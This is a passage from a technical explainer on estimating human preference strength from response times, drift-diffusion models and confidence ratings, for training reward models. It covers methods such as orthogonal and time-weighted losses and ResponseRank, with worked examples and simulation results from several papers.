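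The method needs several answers to each pair. With only one, the ratio is plus or minus one divided by a single noisy response time, so very short times produce huge values. Averaging these ratios makes near-ties look 83 percent stronger than they are. Five answers per pair reduce the overestimate to 14 percent, and twenty reduce it to 3 percent. The method therefore suits a system that keeps questioning the same person, as Li and colleagues intended, but not most chatbot datasets, which hold one answer per pair.

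### Finding the best option within a time budget

In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks an action and learns from the result. Each action is called an arm, after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine whose payouts a gambler can discover only by playing. In a linear bandit, the value of an arm is a weighted sum of its features, so a result from one arm also helps to estimate the others. In best-arm identification, the algorithm is judged only on whether it names the best arm at the end.

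Li and colleagues adapt an existing elimination algorithm by setting its budget in seconds of the person's time rather than in number of questions.

1. Divide the time equally between several phases, holding back a small reserve in case an answer runs over.

2. Decide how often to ask about each pair in the current phase. The standard design ignores preference strength. It looks for the mix of questions that gives the most precise estimate of whichever difference between the remaining arms is hardest to estimate.

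3. Draw pairs at random from this mix until the phase's time runs out. The algorithm can't fix the number of questions beforehand, because it doesn't know how long the answers will take.

4. Estimate the weights from the choices and times, rank the arms and keep the best fraction. In one simulation with 17 snacks, the algorithm kept a sixth of them, rounded up, so 17 snacks became three and then one.

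The alternative, a weak-preference design, favours pairs that are close to a tie according to the previous phase's estimate. This makes sense for an algorithm that uses only choices, because choices reveal little about preference strength when one option is clearly preferred.

The researchers compared these versions using three existing datasets.

| Task | People | Arms per person | Average barrier | Average non-decision time |
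|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between gambles on snacks | 42 | 31–95 | 1.44 | 0.75 s |
| Saying yes or no to a snack | 31 | 17 | 1.10 | 0.37 s |
| Choosing between two snacks | 39 | 21 | 1.34 | 0.64 s |

The second dataset is Clithero's, and the third covers the hungry participants whose snack choices Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki studied. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's real choices and times, then used it to simulate new choices and times in response to the algorithm's questions. They ran each version 300 times per simulated person.

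Adding response times lowered the chance of naming the wrong arm in all three datasets. The weak-preference design with choices alone did worse than the standard design did with or without response times. Li and colleagues give two reasons. Close pairs take longer to answer, so the same time budget yields fewer answers. The algorithm can't reliably find close pairs without already knowing the person's preferences.

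Another of their simulations, with ten arms and 50 questions, supports this explanation. The researchers gave the weak-preference design the person's true preferences and ignored how long answers took. With choices alone, the design now beat the standard one as long as preferences were moderately strong. So seeking out near-ties can work in principle, but it loses its advantage once the algorithm has to estimate which questions are near-ties and account for the extra time they take. The standard design using both choices and response times still did better than either design using choices alone.

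Accounting for decision time also changes which question is best. When only choices are used, a question at u = 1.2 gives the most information about a weight, but one at about u = 1.5 gives the most information per second of decision time. When response times are used too, the information per second keeps rising as pairs get clearer.

Two older formulas performed well less consistently than the new estimator. Both use the log-odds of the choices, which are infinite when every answer agrees. The usual fix is to count five out of five as four and a half out of five, which gives log-odds of 2.2. The same fix gives 3.7 for twenty out of twenty, so the estimate for a very clear pair depends partly on how many times the algorithm presented it.

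The simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so these results show how much response times would help if the model were right. Everything in the fitted models, including how strongly speed depended on preference, came from the real participants' data. Real annotators also get distracted, and Li and colleagues warn that this may make response times from crowdsourcing unreliable.

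The same caution applies to their finding that non-decision time hardly matters. The algorithm did about as well when they left non-decision time in the recorded times. But in these datasets, the average non-decision time was only about a third of the decision time that the average barrier implies for a tie. When people compare two chatbot answers, reading them can take many times longer than deciding between them.

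### Training a reward model on one answer per pair

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis's *Preference Learning with Response Time* deals with the more common situation in which people judge each pair once and the reward model may be a neural network. Let r be the difference between the scores that the model gives the two options, c the choice and t the decision time. With a = 1, the mean choice equals the true r times the mean decision time, so an obvious way to train the model is to minimize the average of

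(c − r t̂)²,

where t̂ is a prediction of the mean decision time for that pair. Using the recorded time t in place of t̂ would not work, because single times vary so much that near-ties would look 40 percent weaker than they are.

This plain squared loss is fragile because any error in t̂ makes r wrong too. If t̂ is 10 percent too high, r is 9 percent too low, and collecting more answers doesn't help unless t̂ improves. Mean decision times are also hard to predict. They peak at a tie, so they don't follow a simple formula in the features even when the scores do.

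The proposed solution is a Neyman-orthogonal loss, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Such a loss has an extra term that cancels the effect of small errors in quantities that the researcher has to estimate along the way. Here it uses a rough first estimate r₀ of the score difference, which can come from an ordinary reward model trained on the choices. The new loss is the average of

(c − (t − t̂) r₀ − r t̂)².

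If t̂ is too high, the recorded times fall short of it on average. The middle term then raises the target for r t̂ by about as much as the error in t̂ had inflated it. What remains is

error in r = (error in t̂) × (error in r₀) / t̂.

If t̂ is 10 percent too high and r₀ is 20 percent too low, r is less than 2 percent too low. If either estimate is exactly right, an error in the other doesn't affect r.

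A team can fit r₀ and t̂ on half of the data and train the final model on the other half. It doesn't need a separate model for t̂, because the drift-diffusion formula tanh(r₀)/r₀ converts the first score difference, r₀, into a predicted time. If the barrier a is unknown, a second version of the loss uses a prediction of the mean choice in place of r₀, and the model learns r/a.

A wrong non-decision time appears to have a first-order effect, although Sawarni and colleagues state that the effect is only second-order. If a team subtracts too little reading time, the recorded times and the predictions based on them are too long by the same amount. The difference t − t̂ stays the same, so the extra term can't correct the error. An excess of 0.1 units makes r about 9 percent too low near a tie and 17 percent too low at u = 2. Halving the excess roughly halves these errors, whereas it would quarter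 a second-order error. The orthogonal loss therefore protects against a poor model of decision times, but not against errors in measuring them.

### Why strong preferences favour the times

For linear reward models, the same paper proves that the variance of a choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, whereas under the orthogonal loss it grows only linearly. Each extra unit of u makes reversals about seven times rarer, but mean decision times shrink only roughly as 1/u.

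The next table gives the number of answers needed to estimate u with a standard error of 10 percent, assuming that a = 1, all pairs have the same preference strength, and decision times contain no reading time.

| Utility difference u | Choices alone | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 510 | 430 |
| 1 | 240 | 130 |
| 2 | 350 | 52 |
| 4 | 4,700 | 25 |

The last row is too optimistic for real data, because at u = 4 almost every reversal would be a slip, and small variations in reading time would hide the short decision time.

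Li and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than the one for the orthogonal loss, which averages over the pairs. Theirs depends on the pair with the shortest mean decision time, so a single very clear pair can weaken it for the whole dataset. It also requires the number of answers to each pair to grow, while the guarantee for the orthogonal loss needs only more answers overall.

In simulations with neural networks and an unknown barrier, the orthogonal loss gave the most accurate scores. With a barrier of 2.5, the mean squared error was 20.2 for choices alone, 13.2 for the plain squared loss and 10.1 for the orthogonal loss. Regret, the reward lost by following the model's picks, was 0.376 for choices alone, 0.317 for the plain loss and 0.309 for the orthogonal loss, so the two losses that used response times were much closer on this measure. With a barrier of 0.5, the plain and orthogonal losses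 tied. The orthogonal correction therefore seems to matter more for measuring preference strength than for picking the better option.

The largest experiment used real prompts and images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images that AI systems generated from text prompts. The researchers treated the scores from an existing reward model, PickScore, as the truth and simulated both choices and response times from the differences between those scores. They then trained a four-layer network on numerical summaries of the prompts and images, and tested it on 10,000 new pairs. The orthogonal loss again produced lower error and regret than either alternative. This shows that the method can work with neural networks and complex inputs, but because the times were simulated, it doesn't show that people's response times contain enough information about images to be useful.

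### Weighting each answer by its time

A simpler loss avoids predicting decision times at all. In Echenique, Fallah and Jordan's *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, the model predicts the ratio u/a directly. Call this prediction g. Training minimizes the average of

t g² / 2 − c g.

The second part rewards the model for agreeing with the choice, and the first penalizes strong predictions, more heavily the longer the person took. For a single answer, the minimum is at g = c/t, the noisy ratio that caused trouble before. But training adds up the losses before finding the minimum, so the noise averages out. In the example with ten answers, the choices multiplied by their formality differences sum to 18, and the times multiplied by the squares of those differences sum to 110. The weight is 18/110, or 0.164, almost the same as before. The calculation would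 work equally well with ten different pairs.

In the basic drift-diffusion model, minimizing this loss is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. So when the barrier is known and the sample is large, no other standard method can estimate preference strength more precisely from the same choices and times. The orthogonal loss is equally precise when all preferences are equally strong and somewhat less precise when their strength varies. Neither paper tests the two losses against each other.

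Echenique, Fallah and Jordan prove that for linear models the squared error in the predicted utility differences falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers, so four times as many answers cut it to a quarter. This holds even when some features are nearly redundant, such as length in words and length in characters. Standard results for that case guarantee only 1/√n, which would require sixteen times as many answers for the same improvement. Logistic regression on choices can also reach 1/n, but its constant grows steeply as preferences get stronger, so response times help mostly by making that constant smaller.

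Combining the two kinds of regression also gives the barrier, a. The time-weighted loss estimates u/a, while logistic regression on the choices estimates au, so dividing the second estimate by the first gives a². In the ten-answer example, the logistic weight is 0.78 per point of formality and the time-weighted estimate is 0.164. Their ratio is 4.8, so the barrier is about 2.2 and the underlying weight per point of formality is about 0.36. Ten answers are far too few to trust these numbers, but with more data a team could use such estimates to predict how long future questions will take.

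The method also works when people lean towards one side before reading, as long as the lean averages zero across questions. The running total then starts at zero on average, so the mean choice divided by the mean time is still exactly u/a. Maximum likelihood would require the full distribution of these starting points and would be very hard to compute. A constant lean towards the left-hand answer still causes bias unless the sides are balanced.

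If the barriers fall over time, the ratio becomes u divided by the typical barrier height at the time of the answer. Answers to close pairs come later, when the barriers are lower, so preferences for those pairs look too strong compared with those for clear pairs.

### A test with real response times

The same paper applies the method to 100 people who each made about 141 choices between a smaller amount of money now and $10 later. The researchers trained models on each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The model got 6.3 percent of the predictions wrong when using response times and 7.5 percent wrong without them. A race model, in which evidence for each option builds up separately and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen, got 12.2 percent wrong.

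This is better evidence than the simulations, because both the choices and the times came from people. It is also a cleaner comparison than Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's test with gambles, since the formula for utility was the same with and without the times. But the gain is small, about one fewer error for every two people. Each person had already made 100 choices about only two features, which leaves little for the times to add. The times might help more with fewer choices per person, but the paper doesn't test this.

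The times also changed what the model inferred about people. For almost 90 percent of them, the estimated discount factor was higher with times than without, which means that they seemed more patient. (The paper says at one point that a smaller factor means more patience, which looks like a slip.)

The observed response times varied less than the drift-diffusion model predicts. About 95 percent of them fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, which Echenique, Fallah and Jordan take as a sign of accuracy. If the model were exactly right, that range should contain only about 83 percent of the times on near-ties and fewer on clear pairs. The mismatch probably arises because the model leaves out non-decision time and treats a fairly constant part of each response as decision time.

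### More flexible models of utility

A weighted sum of features can be too simple, because someone may like a little formality but dislike a lot of it. A Gaussian process can learn such a preference without a formula chosen in advance. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes it as a model for learning functions from data. It assumes that similar options have similar values, and it gives a margin of error for each estimate, which helps in choosing the next question.

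Shvartsman, Letham and colleagues (2024), in *Response Time Improves Gaussian Process Models for Perception and Preferences*, include response times in two ways. They either stack several Gaussian processes or use the drift-diffusion model, whose exact formula for response times is an infinite sum that standard fitting methods handle badly. An earlier version, Shvartsman, Letham and Keeley's *Response Time Improves Choice Prediction and Function Estimation for Gaussian Process Models* (2023), replaces that formula with three-parameter skewed distributions. On three real datasets covering perception and preferences, the models that used response times estimated the underlying values and predicted new choices better than the models they were compared with.

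If the barrier and non-decision time are known, the part of the formula that depends on u reduces to the simple time-weighted loss, so the full formula isn't needed. The approximation is most useful when a team has to estimate the barrier and non-decision time together with the utilities.

A team can also estimate preference strength without the drift-diffusion model. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) assumes that response times follow a standard distribution, such as a gamma or Poisson, linked to the difference in value between the options. This avoids assuming decision barriers, but the team still needs to choose a curve that links value to time.

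### Which method to use

The methods place different demands on the data.

| Method | Barrier | Non-decision time | Repeated answers to each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio and regression (Li and colleagues) | Not needed for u/a | Subtract it, unless it is short | Needed |
| Orthogonal loss (Sawarni and colleagues) | Not needed for r/a | Subtract it | Not needed, but requires first estimates of scores and times |
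| Time-weighted loss (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan) | Not needed for u/a | Subtract it | Not needed |
| Gaussian process with drift-diffusion model | Set it or estimate it | Set it or estimate it | Not needed |

For a reward model, the time-weighted loss is the easiest to try first because it changes one line of the training code and needs no extra model. The orthogonal loss is worth trying if single response times are so erratic that training becomes unstable, though it also uses the recorded times. Neither loss suits a pool of annotators with different preferences or barriers. Echenique and colleagues extend the approach to such groups, and *ResponseRank* avoids some of the difficulty by using only the order of the times.

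The team needs to deal with long interruptions first. If one of the 2-second answers to pair B had taken ten minutes because the annotator left the room, the estimated weight would fall from 0.164 to 0.003. The team can keep the choice by replacing its time with the annotator's average for pairs that are about equally close.

Reading time can cause larger errors, because leaving it in the response times makes strong and weak preferences look too similar. A logistic regression on enough choices alone would avoid this error, so including badly measured times can make the estimates worse than omitting them.

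A simple control is to train three reward models on the same answers and test them on held-out choices. The first model is trained on only the choices, the second on the choices and their times, and the third on the choices with each annotator's times shuffled between pairs. If the second model doesn't beat both of the others, the times are not adding useful information about preferences, and the team should use the choice-only model.

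## Using response times from many annotators

The methods so far don't suit most chatbot datasets, which pool a few answers from each of many annotators who differ in taste, speed and caution. A quick answer may come from someone who has a strong preference, reads fast or needs little evidence before choosing.

### When a minority cares more

Suppose 1,000 annotators compare two answers to the same request, one with a joke and one without. Eight hundred slightly prefer the joke (u = 0.5). The other 200 find it offensive and strongly prefer the plain answer (u = −3). The average utility difference is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, so the plain answer is better on average. But with a barrier of a = 1, about 585 of the 1,000 choose the joke. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives u = +0.17, and collecting more votes doesn't correct this error.

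The votes are misleading because everyone's choice counts equally. An annotator at u = −3 already picks the plain answer almost every time, so a stronger preference for it would barely change the result.

Dividing the mean choice by the mean decision time makes the estimate slightly worse, at +0.21, because the people who care least take longest and so get more weight. But the times do contain the missing information. Choices of the joke take 0.92 units of time on average, while choices of the plain answer take 0.64 because nearly half of them come from the offended minority.

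Whether developers should target the average is a separate question. The average lets 200 people outweigh 800, and some developers would rather follow the majority or give each group its own chatbot.

### Watching the votes come in

In *Time will tell*, Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer prove that response times can show which option has the higher average utility, without any assumption about how utility differences are distributed. They assume only that a larger difference leads to a faster answer. The distribution can describe one person's changing impressions or the tastes of a group.

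Let p be the share of people who choose option x over option y. Let Fx(t) be the share of the choices of x that people have made by time t, and Fy(t) the same for y. If

Fy(t) ≤ p / (1 − p) × Fx(t)

at every time t, then the average utility of x is at least as high as that of y. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler version. If all the annotators start at the same moment and someone counts the votes as they come in, x must never fall behind.

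The next table shows this count for the group above and for a second group in which everyone has the same weak preference for the joke (u = 0.17). The final vote is the same in both.

| Time | Mixed group: joke | Mixed group: plain | Uniform group: joke | Uniform group: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59 | 102 | 54 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 242 | 186 | 132 |
| 1 | 389 | 341 | 371 | 263 |
| 2 | 535 | 396 | 524 | 371 |
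| End | 585 | 415 | 585 | 415 |

In the uniform group, the joke leads throughout, so the condition correctly identifies it as the preferred answer. In the mixed group, neither answer meets the condition, because the plain answer leads at first but the joke wins the final vote. The result is therefore inconclusive, which is at least better than identifying the wrong answer.

If faster answers always reflect stronger preferences, the people who have voted by a given time are those whose preferences exceed a certain strength. If x leads at every time, at least as many people favour x as favour y by any given amount, so the average preference can't favour y. As p approaches one half, this condition requires choices of y to be slower than choices of x. When x wins by a wide margin, it only requires that choices of y not be much faster.

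For a single person who follows the drift-diffusion model, the preferred option always passes the test, whether the barrier is constant or falls over time. If neither option passes in a large pooled sample, the annotators probably have different preferences, or their response times don't reflect how strong their preferences are.

The check needs many judgments of the same pair. With 100 annotators instead of 1,000, the first row for the mixed group would be about 6 against 10, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Few datasets have even 100 judgments of one pair, so a team could instead group similar pairs, such as all those in which only one answer contains a joke.

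*Time will tell* also shows how to rank two options that nobody has compared directly, if the utility differences are spread symmetrically around their average. Suppose 80 percent of people choose answer C over A, and 75 percent choose C over B. The 20 percent who prefer A have a utility difference below zero. By symmetry, another 20 percent favour C by more than twice the average difference. They are the fastest quarter of those who chose C, so the 25th percentile of their times corresponds to twice the average difference. For C against B, the corresponding percentile is the 33rd.

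If the first of these times is six seconds and the second is four, C's average lead over A is smaller than its lead over B, so A is better than B. The choice shares alone would suggest the opposite. Comparing mean or median times between pairs can also mislead, because the right percentile depends on how the vote split.

### Estimating the average preference

Echenique and colleagues go further and estimate the size of the average utility difference. Their method gives each answer a weight w(t) that depends on its decision time. It counts the weight as positive if the annotator chose the first option and negative otherwise, then averages over all the answers. The result is an unbiased estimate of the average u, even if every annotator has different preferences and answers only once.

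The weight is a ratio of two infinite sums over c = a, 3a, 5a and so on:

w(t) = sum of (c²/t − 1) exp(−c²/2t) / sum of ±c exp(−c²/2t),

where the signs in the lower sum alternate, starting with plus. For quick answers this is close to a/t − 1/a.

| Decision time (a = 1) | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

In the basic drift-diffusion model, a person's choice and decision time are independent once u and the barrier are fixed. The average signed weight is therefore the mean choice, tanh(au), times the average weight. This product equals u when the average weight is u / tanh(au), and Echenique and colleagues prove that only one smooth function of time has that average for every u. With this function, each annotator's signed weight equals their own u on average. The weight falls steadily with time, so an option that leads the running count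 throughout also gets the higher estimated average.

For the joke example, the method gives −0.2 on average, with a margin of error of about 0.15 for 1,000 answers. This weighted estimate is noisier than a choice-only estimate. On an exact tie where everyone agrees, it needs about 3.2 times as many answers for the same precision. The weighted estimate is worth using when the bias in the choices is larger than this extra noise.

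The same idea works when people judge different pairs. A linear regression of the signed weights on the feature differences estimates the average importance of each feature, such as formality.

The weight depends on the barrier, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the times alone. Let L(λ) be the average of exp(−λt) over all the answers. When λ is large, only very fast answers contribute. Their frequency depends mostly on the barrier, because preferences have had little time to affect the running total. The estimate is

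a ≈ (ln L(λ) − ln L(4λ)) / √(2λ).

Using two values of λ cancels most of the error that remains with one.

This makes the method fragile, because some of the fastest answers in real annotation are guesses. Suppose 1,000 people judge an exact tie with barrier a = 1, and ten of them click at random after 0.05 units of time. With the λ the paper recommends for this sample size, the barrier estimate falls from 1 to about 0.57. An estimate that low shrinks weak preferences to about a fifth of their true size. The guesses also get huge weights, so a team has to remove them before using the method.

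Reading time is also a problem, because even a constant delay of a fraction of a second makes the two-value formula grow without limit as λ increases. A version with three values of λ corrects for this, but the paper has no proven method for delays that vary between annotators who each answer once. For long chatbot answers, it suggests adding length as another feature of the pair. But such a feature changes which answer people lean towards, while a long text slows everyone down whichever answer they prefer.

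### Tests of the average-preference method

In simulations with up to ten million answers, the Bradley-Terry estimate's error eventually stopped falling, while the time-based estimate's error kept shrinking. The results were only moderately worse when the barrier was estimated rather than known. All the simulated annotators had the same barrier and no reading time.

Even then, the bias in the choices was sometimes small. In one test the true average was 0.25, and the model's formulas imply that an estimate from choices alone would converge on 0.22. They also imply that the time-based estimate, even with a known barrier, would need around 2,000 answers before its lower bias made up for its extra noise. Teams with small datasets might therefore do better using choices alone.

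Echenique and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier dataset of choices between money now and $10 later, using 13,793 choices by 98 people. This time they ignored who made each choice. They drew random samples of up to 5,000 choices and estimated how much the group cared about money and delay on average. They compared the direction of each estimate with a target, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The time-based method reached about 0.998, an error of about 4 degrees, while Bradley-Terry levelled off between 0.993 and 0.994, an error of about 6.5 degrees.

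The improvement is small, and the target is the average of separate choice-only models for each person, not the true average preference. Those models estimate au instead of u, so more cautious people count for more in the target. The result shows that anonymous choices with response times can come close to what a team would learn by tracking each person. But a team with annotator IDs and enough answers from each person can fit the separate models directly.

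### Annotators who need different amounts of evidence

The method assumes that all annotators have the same barrier. If barriers vary, the estimate from the fastest answers approaches the lowest barrier as the data grow, not the average one. Suppose half the annotators are hasty, with a = 0.7, and half are careful, with a = 1. With enough data, the method would use 0.7 for everyone, and the preferences of the careful half would count for only 40 to 45 percent of their true size. If careful annotators also tend to have different tastes, for example because they care more about accuracy, the estimated average will lean towards the tastes of the hasty ones.

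Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate barrier for each group the team can identify, such as each type of request or annotation interface. This accounts for differences between groups but not within them. A team can't separate each annotator's barrier from their preference if each person gives only one answer. If it has a few dozen answers from each person, it can at least check whether the barriers differ, by comparing each person's choice-only and time-weighted estimates.

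A deeper problem with adding up utilities across people is that it assumes everyone's u is on the same scale, which response times can't confirm. Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and Echenique and colleagues avoid this limit by measuring the strength of preferences as well as their order. But the drift-diffusion model measures strength relative to the noise in a person's impressions, so someone with noisier impressions will look as if they care less.

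### Adapting to a new person from a few examples

A team could build a reward model that adjusts to each person instead of estimating one average. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes a way to do this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. The trained model takes several of a person's earlier choices as examples and predicts that person's next choice without being retrained.

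A simple one-layer transformer trained on choices alone can provably stay wrong about people unlike those in its training data, however large that data is. Choice probabilities flatten out as preferences get stronger, and this network can apply only a fixed linear conversion, which can't correct for the flattening for everyone. The mean choice divided by the mean decision time increases linearly with preference strength u, so the same network can adapt correctly when it is also given decision times.

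The following table gives the percentage of choices that a larger network, GPT-2, predicted correctly. The food data come from 42 people who chose between gambles on snacks. The network received 16 examples from each new person or group.

| Data | Type of person | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Familiar | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| Simulated | Unfamiliar | 69.4 | 87.5 |
| Food gambles | Familiar | 67.5 | 71.0 |
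| Food gambles | Unfamiliar | 63.1 | 70.5 |

In the simulation, using response times produced a large gain for unfamiliar people but a small loss for familiar ones. On the food data, response times helped both groups. With only four examples, the gain for unfamiliar people was 2.4 percentage points instead of 7.4.

Sun and colleagues prove only that the simple network cannot adapt from choices alone, although they describe such adaptation as fundamentally impossible. A logistic regression on enough of the new person's choices would recover the relative weight that person gives each feature. Response times therefore probably help most when a person has given few answers. The method's guarantee also assumes that several people with identical preferences answer every question, so that the network can use averages instead of single noisy times. A developer would first have to find such groups.

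### Ranking comparisons within one annotator

*ResponseRank* makes weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of the times, and only among comparisons by the same annotator or within another group whose times are comparable. If an annotator took 4 seconds on one pair and 9 on another, the method assumes that the first preference was probably stronger, but assumes nothing about how much stronger. It needs no barrier, and an annotator who takes twice as long on every pair produces the same ranking.

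Training uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from choices to rankings. Let s₁ be the score difference that the reward model predicts between the chosen and rejected answers in the faster comparison, and s₂ the same for the slower one. The method adds a dummy item with a score of zero at the bottom of the ranking. The probability of the observed order is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1).

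Training maximizes this probability. With s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, the probability is 0.46, and with the two values swapped it is 0.14. Both assignments predict both choices correctly, but training favours the one that gives the faster choice the larger difference. The dummy item penalizes negative differences, which predict the wrong choice. With one comparison in the ranking, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so a team can mix timed and untimed answers.

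Single response times are noisy, so many of the rankings will be backwards. Ranking within annotators also doesn't show whether one annotator cares more than another, so we can't use it to tell whether the 200 people who dislike the joke outweigh the 800 who like it.

In simulations, *ResponseRank* matched the Bradley-Terry model's results with 61 to 83 percent of the data. Each training set had only 50 comparisons, divided among five groups that answered at very different speeds. The table gives the percentage of new choices that the models predicted correctly after training on all 50, averaged over 100 runs.

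| Simulated data | Choices only | Times ranked within groups | Times ranked across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise in choices or times | 77.7 | 82.1 | 73.3 |
| Moderate noise | 76.9 | 80.8 | 71.0 |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

The gain was smallest for the drift-diffusion data, which had the noisiest times. Using the times but ignoring differences in speed between groups was worse than not using the times at all. The method also improved estimates of preference strength. The correlation between predicted and true strength rose from 0.50 to 0.56 for the drift-diffusion data, and from 0.53 to 0.68 with moderate noise.

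### The test on chatbot answers

The same paper tested the method on MultiPref, in which 227 people compared pairs of chatbot answers, with four people judging each pair. To imitate an ordinary dataset, the researchers used one randomly chosen person's choice for each pair and excluded ties, which left roughly 25 training comparisons per annotator. They ranked the response times within each annotator and within groups of similar text length, two comparisons at a time. The next table shows scores on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test, averaged over 30 runs.

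| Information added to the choices | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.6 |
| Response times | 47.2 |
| Random rankings | 47.7 |
| Annotator's own label, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Adding the times lowered the score by 5.4 points and did no better than adding random rankings. On new pairs from MultiPref itself, adding the times raised the share of choices predicted correctly from 70.9 percent to 72.4 percent. This gain came from less overfitting rather than from the times, because random rankings reached 72.2 percent and choices alone reached 74.2 percent when the researchers stopped training earlier.

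Using annotator agreement added 3.0 points. The agreement score counted a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, and subtracted votes for the other answer. With this score, the reward model matched the choice-only result using about 30 percent fewer pairs, but each pair needed four people, so it took about 2.8 times as many answers. The paper doesn't test whether using the same effort to label more pairs once each would have worked better. Using the agreement scores as soft labels in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model added only 0.5 points, which could be chance, so how a team uses agreement may matter as much as having it.

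The response times failed because they barely correlated with agreement between annotators, which the researchers used as a stand-in for preference strength. The correlation was −0.05 overall and −0.08 within annotators, where a perfect signal would give −1. Response time depended far more on text length, with a correlation of 0.47 within annotators. When only texts of similar length were compared, the correlation with agreement weakened from −0.08 to −0.05, partly because people also agreed slightly less about longer texts.

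### Whether the long form was to blame

The researchers' main explanation is MultiPref's long annotation form. Annotators also had to judge how helpful, truthful and harmless the answers were, say how strong their preference was, and give reasons. The recorded time covers all of these steps, so only part of it was spent on the main choice.

The form could explain the result. If the correlation between decision time and agreement were −0.3, extra time unrelated to preference would weaken it to −0.08 if its standard deviation were about 3.6 times that of decision time. For decision times with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the time spent on the rest of the task would need a standard deviation of about 14 seconds, which is easy to believe for a form that asks for written reasons.

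But differences in reading time could easily be as large, and a shorter form wouldn't remove them. De Langis and colleagues' study accounted for length and asked for reasons only after the choice, but found only a weak link between response times and agreement. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of preference strength, which may partly explain the weak link.

The explanation remains untested. A team could test it by randomly assigning half of its annotators to make only the main choice and the other half to fill in the full form for the same pairs. If the link between time and agreement is much stronger in the choice-only group, the form was a large part of the problem. If the link is equally weak in both groups, shortening the form won't make the times useful.

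### A procedure for a mixed group

1. Decide whether the goal is the average preference, the majority's choice or a separate model for each person. Response times matter most for the average, because that is where the votes of a strongly motivated minority count for too little.

2. Look for such a minority before changing the training. Pick a feature that people are likely to disagree about, collect several hundred timed answers to pairs that differ mainly in that feature, and count the votes in order of response time. If the side that wins overall is behind among the early votes, the choices may misstate the average.

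3. Check that the early votes aren't just from fast readers. Repeat the count after dividing each time by that annotator's median on a standard set of pairs. This removes some differences in speed, but also some real differences in how strongly people feel about everything.

4. Estimate the barrier again after removing the fastest 1 percent of answers. If it changes a lot, don't use the time-based average, because a few answers are determining the result.

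5. For a reward model, start with rankings of two comparisons by the same annotator. When the *ResponseRank* researchers shuffled half of the agreement scores, training with longer rankings did worse than using choices alone, while rankings of two held up much better. Train a control with random rankings, and tune how long the choice-only model trains, so that less overfitting doesn't look like a benefit of the times.

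## Asking annotators how sure they are

Response times are an indirect measure of preference strength, and so far a poor one for chatbot answers. A team can also ask annotators directly. The form can include an "about equal" button, offer graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better", replace the buttons with a slider, or follow each choice with a question about confidence. These questions add little work because the annotator has already read both answers. But they don't all measure the same thing, and people use the same labels differently.

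### Confidence and strength are different

Confidence is how sure someone is that they chose the better option, while preference strength is how much better they think it is. If two answers differ only in a spelling mistake, an annotator can be certain that the correctly spelled one is slightly better. Someone without medical training who compares two treatment plans may think that one is much better and still worry that they chose the wrong one.

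Suppose one annotator judges the difference to be 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another judges it to be 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2. If their errors follow a normal distribution, the first should be more than 99.9 percent sure of the direction and the second only 84 percent sure, although the second sees a difference ten times as large.

Confidence is a better guide than strength of preference to whether someone would repeat a choice, which is what the Bradley-Terry model describes. If an annotator's confidence were perfectly accurate, being 90 percent sure of making the same choice again would mean a utility difference of u = 1.1. Strength matters for trade-offs between requests, which is why Whitfill and Slocum asked people what they would pay. Annotators could read "How strongly do you prefer this answer?" as a question about either confidence or strength.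 "How much better is it?" is clearer for strength, and "How likely are you to choose it again tomorrow?" is clearer for confidence.

### What confidence depends on

Most of the evidence comes from people choosing between snacks. In an influential early study, *Confidence in value-based choice* (2013), de Martino, Fleming and colleagues explained confidence as a product of the same accumulating evidence that leads to the choice. When people were more confident, they chose faster and their choices matched their earlier ratings better.

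*Evidence or Confidence* found the same pattern in pooled data from three later studies. It estimated that if people picked the higher-rated option 75 percent of the time when they were unsure, they would pick it about 92 percent of the time when they were sure, given the same difference in ratings. For pairs of similar difficulty, unsure choices took about half a second longer than sure ones. That gap was larger than the one between close and clear pairs, so response times were more closely related to confidence than to the difference in value.

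Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017) found in *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions* that people were more likely to reverse a choice when they saw it again if they had been unsure the first time. This effect was clearest in people whose confidence was generally accurate. Confident choices were also more consistent with a single ranking of the options.

But confidence also responds to things that have little to do with preference strength. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (Brus, Aebersold and colleagues, 2021), 33 people rated snacks twice and then chose between pairs. The more a person liked the two snacks overall, the more confident they were in their choice, although their choices were no more consistent. Overall liking affected confidence several times as much as the difference between the snacks did (0.28 against 0.05 on a standardized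 scale). *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) found the same bias when people chose among three options. An annotator may therefore report more confidence about two excellent answers than about two poor ones that differ by the same amount.

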